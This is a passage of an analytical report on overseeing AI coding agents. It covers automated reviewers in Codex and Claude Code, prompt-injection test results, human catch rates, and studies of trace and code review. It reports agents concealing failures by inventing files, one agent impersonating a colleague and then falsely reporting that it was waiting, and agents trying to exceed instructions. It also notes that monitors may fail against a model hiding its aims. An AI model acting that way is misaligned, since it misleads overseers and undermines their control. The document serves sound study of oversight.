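Trębacz and colleagues measured misses mainly on artificial cases, since dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreaching actions. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections in the three categories that OpenAI used for its main figure, which include the theft of secrets. The miss rate rose to 9.8% when destructive deletion and data tampering were added, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious. On a harder set of whole tasks, it missed 3.9%, but a task counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. The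 9.7% comes from artificial cases and Anthropic's 17% from real ones, so comparing them is little help in judging which reviewer is better.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on both products. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

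That result reveals very little about auto mode's reviewer. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The Codex figures are more informative about layered protections, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode, which has no sandbox or reviewer. The protected mode cut that by about 69%, but the test can't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

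### The other layers around Codex at OpenAI

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the controls that OpenAI uses alongside Auto-review when its own employees work with Codex. Administrators require Codex to run in the sandbox, and employees can't override this requirement. A network policy lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks a list of forbidden ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Other rules check how a command begins, and they let harmless everyday commands run without approval while blocking certain dangerous ones or requiring approval for them.

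These rules don't depend on anyone's judgement at the time, so a persuasive message can't get a network block lifted. Auto-review handles requests that are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. The sandbox can also fail, as it did in some of the 2026 incidents discussed later.

OpenAI also keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's protected store and lets employees use Codex only through the company's workspace. This makes their activity available in the company's logs, which record what the user asked for, which actions Codex took, who or what approved them, the results, and which network connections the policy allowed or blocked.

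When security software on an employee's computer flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent reads Codex's logs to try to determine whether the event was expected behaviour, an honest mistake or something more serious. It then passes its analysis to the security team. The logs help because ordinary security records can show that a file changed, but not what the user had asked Codex to do.

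Alerts and the triage agent thus filter what the security team sees. An action that triggers no alert won't reach the team by this route, and any alert that does reach it comes with the agent's interpretation. OpenAI gives no catch rate for the triage agent or the team, so outsiders can't calculate how much either adds. A company that installs Codex doesn't get these layers automatically. Codex exports detailed logs only if the company turns the export on, and it hides the text of users' requests unless the company also chooses to record it.

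### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

In Anthropic's study, paid testers and the automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, which makes it possible to calculate what a person adds to the automated review. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
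|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would catch 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone catches 89.0%, so adding a person to every decision would raise the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

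If the two made mistakes independently, the joint catch rate would be

1 − (0.110 × 0.864) = 90.5%,

where 0.110 and 0.864 are the miss rates of the reviewer and the testers. The actual figure is lower because the testers did worst on the commands where they were most needed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Some commands may simply be hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 1,053 cases were separate, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and many repetitions of a few commands would weaken the evidence.

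What matters for the pair is the person's catch rate on whatever the automated reviewer misses. In symbols,

joint catch rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*,

where *a* is the automated reviewer's catch rate and *h* is the person's catch rate on the actions it allows. Here *h* is 5.2%. Someone who caught half of those 116 commands would bring the total to 94.5%, a worthwhile improvement. The problem in this study is the weakness of the human layer.

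Even this small improvement requires somebody to answer every prompt. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, people like these testers would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the automated reviewer had allowed. They would also refuse some harmless commands. The real number of prompts is probably higher, because the testers did not know that an automated reviewer was checking the same commands, and Skitka's students missed more when they had an automated aid.

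It also assumes that either party can block a command. If the automated reviewer instead sent each command it would otherwise block to a person who could overrule it, only the 137 commands that both the reviewer and the tester rejected would stay blocked, and the catch rate would fall from 89.0% to 13.0%. People who receive a specific warning would surely do better than these testers, who received none. Still, letting a person overrule the reviewer can correct false alarms but can also let dangerous actions through. This is a reason to return a refusal to the agent first, as both products do, and to have the reviewer review an action again after the user approves it, as Codex does.

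### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved harm at or above this level that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

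These are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither mode was safer. Such a difference is plausible because auto mode sessions can run longer, giving the safety systems more to flag. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or what share of all sessions they were.

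Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic describes Manual mode as suited to sensitive work. If people followed that advice, the manual sessions would have involved more live databases and other things that an agent could seriously damage. Anthropic used data only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and these may differ from the accounts of companies with the most to lose. It doesn't report checking the grading model against human judgement.

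Session length probably biases the comparison the other way. A longer session contains more actions and so more chances for something to go wrong, which should raise the share of auto mode sessions with serious harm. Anthropic's comparison is some evidence that auto mode did not make serious harm more common among flagged sessions, but it cannot establish that switching to auto mode more than halves the risk.

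### Warnings about high-stakes work

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and said it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default in August, Anthropic still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves when changing important production systems.

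This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which human reviewers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Both can be right if programmers who know they are about to change a live system are much more careful than the reviewers in the study were. In that case the benefit comes from the programmers' extra care, and a company won't get it just by switching everyone back to Manual mode.

An ask rule is a more selective option that makes Claude Code request permission for kinds of command the user or their company chose in advance, such as those that send code to a shared project. The automated reviewer handles the rest, so the user sees fewer prompts. Ask rules can miss commands because they match how a command begins, and the same action can be written in several ways. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends that administrators set a deny rule, which applies before the reviewer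 and which users can't override.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and report that testers found cases in which it wrongly approved commands. They also say it isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately conceals its aims, because it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, not what the agent does inside it. For that risk, they recommend other kinds of monitoring, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

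### The jobs left to people

Someone has to set the policy that the automated reviewer applies. In Claude Code, this mostly means describing in ordinary prose which code repositories, storage and internal services belong to the organisation, so that the reviewer can identify anything external. People can also add actions to block or allow. A mistake in the policy can affect many later decisions. For example, a developer's personal exception can override one of the company's ordinary blocking rules, and someone who writes a new list of rules without including the built-in ones discards them.

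Claude Code can draft the description from the project and the commands Claude ran in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and makes any corrections afterwards. This means an AI system helps write the policy for the reviewer that checks it. A single approval may apply to thousands of later actions, so users have good reason to read the draft more carefully than a permission prompt.

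People also approve plans. In plan mode, Claude normally can't edit the project until the user accepts its plan. The first option on the approval screen accepts the plan and starts auto mode, so for many tasks, choosing it may be the user's last decision before the work is finished. Another option accepts the plan but still requires the user to approve each edit. Users can also rewrite the plan, which gives them more control than just accepting or rejecting it.

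Escalations are rarer than permission prompts but harder to answer well. In OpenAI's snapshot, 3 of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. At Gusto, about one session in ten included a block by auto mode's reviewer, though Claude often recovers without help. The user can look up the blocked command, but the explanation is often only the name of the rule the command matched, such as "Data Exfiltration".

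Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about their systems. That is probably right, because dangerous actions are so rare. But an agent that keeps trying to exceed its instructions would also be blocked repeatedly, and Anthropic introduced the limit on repeated blocks partly to stop such an agent. The person responding has to work out which of these is happening, and if they expect a false alarm, they may add an exception to the policy when they should have stopped the agent.

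Judging finished work becomes more important because both products let the agent edit project files without asking. At the autonomous-driving company Nuro, agents run overnight in auto mode and leave finished pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. By default, auto mode blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so a person still checks the result even when no one approved the individual edits. Reviewers may have more to check, however. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, people using it complete about 25% more pull requests, though this figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase.

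Finally, people investigate alerts. The action has usually happened by the time an alert reaches OpenAI's security team, so the team decides whether it was a mistake or something worse, and how to respond.

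## Supervising an agent while it works

Between accepting a plan and judging the finished work, a person can watch the agent run and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this kind of supervision in records of Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026, shortly before the company released auto mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which lasts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

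### Why users interrupt

Anthropic concludes that, as people gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this account, but the product's design would also produce part of the pattern. A user who answers permission prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, whereas a user who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt. Someone who switched them off would therefore interrupt more, even if they objected to the agent's work only as often as before.

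The figures don't show whether interruptions catch errors, because Anthropic doesn't report how many turns contained an error or how many of those the user stopped. It did use Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If these proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt about 3 turns in 100 to add context or correct something.

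Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them, as Anthropic acknowledges. Among its own staff, however, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as encouraging, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users as evidence of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, the number of interventions is a poor measure of how well people supervise.

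### How far agents run before a person steps in

Most turns in Claude Code leave little to supervise, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns leave more, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Outside coding products, many companies built agents that ran only a few steps before a person intervened. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents from 28 July to 29 October 2025, and analysed 86 systems that were already in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 systems with data on this question, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. These figures are now a year old, and the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks.

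In interviews about 20 deployed systems, developers told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately limited the number of steps in each run because problems were complex, agents planned unpredictably and long runs were slow. Sixteen of the systems followed a sequence set in advance by the developers. One that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A person who checks in after a few steps of a fixed sequence knows roughly what to expect, which is much easier than following an agent that chooses its own steps. But the survey counted the steps between interventions, and doesn't show how often the person found anything wrong.

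People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents its customers had built and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified a human who wasn't there.

### What developers do instead of watching

Interruption rates don't show how closely people watch between interruptions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

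The developers described four kinds of oversight work. First, before giving the agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. Second, they planned the task with the agent, often dividing it into small pieces or writing the crucial lines of code themselves. Third, they monitored the agent as it ran. Fourth, they reviewed and corrected what it produced.

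They rarely did the third. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, which may explain some of the interruptions in Anthropic's data. Correcting an agent halfway through also worked badly. One developer found that the agent stayed off track even when given the right context, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

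Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that careful planning made monitoring seem unnecessary. An agent given a small, well-defined task finishes quickly, and the developer can go straight to the result. If so, these developers had shifted their effort to planning before the run and checking the result afterward. That could be sensible for small tasks, but it would work less well for an agent that runs for an hour.

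The developers took shortcuts even when they reviewed the work afterwards. They judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming it had followed the plan. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed.

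Each shortcut saves time and works when errors leave the kind of sign the reviewer is checking for. None of them would catch the time-zone mistake in the online shop. The plan to add a date check was sound, the tests passed, and a summary of the changes would have looked normal. Two agents that learned from similar code might well make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review, but accept that some carry risks that need to be reduced. Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and some developers did read every line of code going into an important system.

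### What people catch from a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what supervisors miss. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser while a person supervises. The system's trace consists of the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants could also watch the browser live and take control of it.

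Participants in that study supervised the agent on three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculating what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among finished attempts, the person and the agent together produced a wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items in the cart, though the browser showed only two.

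In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the price for a child when it couldn't find one, which it did in six runs. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment, which someone supervising three runs at once can't count on.

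The other two studies tested whether a better display would help. Participants used traces of finished runs to decide whether the agent's answer was right, so these studies measured evaluation of results rather than live supervision. The second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a page, and a flowchart makes that error hard to find because it emphasizes the process.

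Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the third study's interface around the list. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, showed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to highlighted evidence in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

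| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
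| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface did not help participants catch more wrong answers. The small improvement in overall accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster, though with so few people this could be chance.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so an organisation could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new interface, people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones, so doubt was no longer a warning sign. This result rests on 11 missed errors in each condition and needs repeating with more people.

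The green check marks may be one cause. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a check mark, and the reviewer saw the mistake presented as if it had been checked. Checking each requirement independently might work better, but the study didn't test this.

The 54% catch rate is well above the 13.6% for planted commands in Claude Code, but the conditions were far more favourable. Half the answers were wrong, participants had several minutes for each, and they could search the web. Many did the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

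### The case against relying on finished work

If people catch only about half the errors when they review a finished run, supervising the run itself might work better. Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone must judge an agent's actions while it works, because a review at the end comes too late to prevent irreversible damage and the output may not show what went wrong. The shop's agent could deliver a perfect date check after its test run had deleted customer records. Agents also sometimes conceal failures, for example by inventing a file they couldn't obtain. Since an agent chooses its own steps, developers can't test every possible sequence before release.

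Some evidence suggests that a supervisor would have time to act before a run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Half of the original mistakes occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the typical gap between the mistake and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

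In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who checked at almost any point could have seen that something was wrong, but restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

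Wang and colleagues used a language model to find the mistakes, and they told it that every run had failed. Successful runs may also contain plenty of contradictory evidence, as when an agent reads an outdated page and then finds a better one. A supervisor who stopped the agent at each contradiction might therefore interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. The study didn't report a false alarm rate or test whether people would notice the evidence in a long trace.

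Mitchell and colleagues' argument also does not fully support their conclusion. Something has to stop irreversible actions before they happen, but a sandbox or an automated reviewer can do that without a person watching. Human supervision is most useful where the danger depends on something only the person knows, such as which branches they wanted to delete.

### How supervision might weaken the supervisor

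Mitchell and colleagues also extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to weighing evidence and spotting abnormalities, which people practise less when they hand work to an agent. They add a risk that her factory operators did not face, which arises because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next supervisor less careful.

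This loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for parts of it, such as people's preference for models that flatter them, but no case in which supervisors' fatigue has changed an agent. Their evidence for declining ability includes brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising one. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues (Passi is an author of both papers) provide closer evidence. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size in code the agent had written. But people also struggle with a colleague's code, so the cause may be unfamiliarity rather than loss of skill. Researchers have measured loss of skill more directly among clinicians, discussed later with mammography.

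If the effect is real, many people are exposed to it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Remedies for tired supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the workplace. The software could prompt a person to write down their own judgement before it shows the agent's, so that they don't start from the agent's answer. At important decisions, it could prompt them to say what evidence would change their mind. It could also automate checks that need no judgement, so that the person can focus on the rest.

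Employers could have people regularly do the work without AI, train them in the kinds of error to expect, and rotate them between tasks. They could divide a long run into shifts and stop rewarding people for the amount of work they approve. They could also track whether reviewers are getting faster while approving just as much and give a reviewer who misses planted errors a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

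Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new suggestions, so their effect on people supervising agents is largely unknown. Skitka's experiments with students partly support the training proposal. People may resist the software changes, since early evidence suggests users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that the supervisor be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. That would remove the conflict of interest faced by the programmer who just wants the discount bug fixed. But the programmer also knows what the instruction meant, which an independent supervisor would have to find out.

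### Would fewer interruptions work better?

The main objection to live supervision is that it takes too much time. A person who closely watches a 45-minute run spends 45 minutes on it and can't watch five others at the same time. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". By comparison, people in the third trace study took less than four minutes on average to judge a finished answer.

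Anthropic argues from this that a regulation requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding such a requirement, but the poor catch rate at its own permission prompts supports the first part of the argument. The second part is harder to apply, because a developer with a stop button and a live trace can intervene, yet the developers in the interviews rarely looked.

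Fewer interruptions might also leave people more attentive to each one. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since they treat expert attention as scarce and want to reserve it for decisions that need judgement. They also respond to a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. That is a good reason to keep people involved in consequential actions, but it doesn't show that they need to follow everything the agent does in between.

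A person whom the agent interrupts only occasionally has a different problem: they lose track of what has been going on. One participant in the first trace study said that after missing a point in the run, "it's hard for me to go back". Bainbridge's operators used to arrive early for their shifts because they also needed to catch up. Each interruption therefore has to give the person enough context and time to catch up. Otherwise, a supervisor who is rested because interruptions are few could still make an uninformed decision.

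Increasingly, the agent decides when to involve a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of the stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. This spares people from watching for every ambiguity, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. An agent can only ask about an uncertainty it has recognised. In the aquarium task, Magentic-UI asked one participant about Washington residency, but in six runs it made up a child's ticket price and carried on. Three of the people supervising those runs never noticed.

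## Reviewing finished code

Reviewing finished code avoids some of the difficulties of watching an agent work. The code doesn't change while reviewers read it, they can run it as often as they like, and they usually have hours or days to decide. But they often get no sign that anything is wrong, because the agent has already fixed whatever made the tests fail.

### An experiment with silent defects

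Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people find errors that automatic checks miss. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a member's charges. The researchers controlled the agent's code. In two tasks it was correct. In two others it contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

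Participants could not hand in a function until it passed the checks, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so, as with the redesigned trace display, low confidence did not signal an unfixed defect.

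Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, but only for comparing reviews by the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed the defect.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that delegating a lot of work to agents doesn't teach people to check it.

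Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer figure includes time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that another five minutes would have been enough to find the remaining defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%, against 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. Judging reviewers by their keyboard activity could therefore reward the wrong people. Eye tracking and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

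### How a reviewer can miss a refund

One function had to calculate how much each club member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's defective version ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations. If the club charges a member £40 and then refunds it, the total should be zero, but this code gives £40.

Rerunning the example supplied with the task will not reveal the error. Asking the agent to "check the code" may not help, because the agent might not think of refunds. Testing a cancelled charge is better, since it checks one of the actual requirements, but the code handles cancellations correctly. The reviewer has to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code. They must then realise that £40 is the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again.

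Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases through these stages.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

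In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, so few failed through laziness. But in 29 of the 43 failures, the participant stopped before testing anything specific to the task. One participant said of the test cases and the compulsory checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The five people who produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it might have done better if they had written down the answer they expected before running the code.

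Nine of the twelve people who reviewed the refund defect fixed it, the highest rate for any task. Only one of twelve fixed the hardest defect, in a function that combined overlapping classes held in the same room. The code used `<=` instead of `<`, so it also combined a class ending at 11:00 with another starting at 11:00 into a single booking. Participants' confidence on this task still averaged 4.08 out of 5. The online shop's time-zone mistake is similar because the checkout fails only near a boundary that an ordinary test is unlikely to reach.

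### What a visible failure does to the next review

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they completed a correct task in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Perhaps a failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

This result is fragile, however. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects overall whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the same round, so failures brought no general improvement. (The paper's 40% for defects after a failure implies 14 fixes, but the two groups add up to 13, so one of the counts is probably wrong.)

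Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had performed, whereas reviewers at work rarely find out so quickly what they missed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They didn't make further checks more often, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they recognised more of the defects that their checks exposed. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement; one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

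The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The functions were short, only seven participants were advanced programmers, and at least one admitted to trying less hard because the stakes were low. A professional who knows the code and will have to repair it later should do better. But a real pull request can involve many files, which makes a defect harder to find. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were also defective, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do. The paper doesn't report how often participants damaged correct code, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the catch rate.

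### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

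The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He et al.'s main estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

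The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
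| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If the shares and the growth figure cover the same period, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

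The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had kept reading as carefully and the code had stayed as good, their comments should have increased along with their approvals. Any one approval without a comment may still be careful, since a reviewer who reads everything and finds no problem may have nothing to write.

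People seemed to review AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Pull requests with this label were just as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the mandate, they also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The decline in human attention therefore seems to have affected all the company's code.

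### Why steady revert rates don't prove steady quality

Over time, a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests were reverts, which undo changes already in the main code, usually because they broke something. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but the results don't rule out a gradual or hidden one.

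A team can revert only the mistakes that somebody notices, so

revert rate = *d* × *n*,

where *d* is the share of merged changes that are defective and *n* is the share of those that someone notices and reverts. If 4% of changes are defective and the team reverts half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If the share of defective changes doubles to 8% but the team now reverts only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%. This could easily happen when fewer people read the code, because they would both let more defects through and notice fewer of them later.

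Engineers also often repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The measure of follow-up fixes in He et al. is too rough to settle the matter because it doesn't show whether a fix involved the same files. The study also had no data on service failures or how hard the code had become to maintain.

The merge rate is even less informative about quality, because the company changed its standard for merging late in the study, when it began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Anthropic also reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. This could mean that agents are writing better code, or that people are noticing fewer of the errors.

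### Review in other organisations

The company's experience may not be typical, because it was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' AI spending. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests with no detectable sign of AI received a review from someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI.

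Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%, though only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, so their use of agents explains only part of the difference. The count also misses AI use that leaves no trace, so some of the "non-AI" code was probably written with AI.

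*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in a sample of open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Some of these may have been rejected, so the finding doesn't show how much unreviewed code the projects accepted. Contributors who didn't own any of the code had their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Ideally, they would get more scrutiny, since people who don't know a project are more likely to misunderstand what its code must do.

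### AI review before human review

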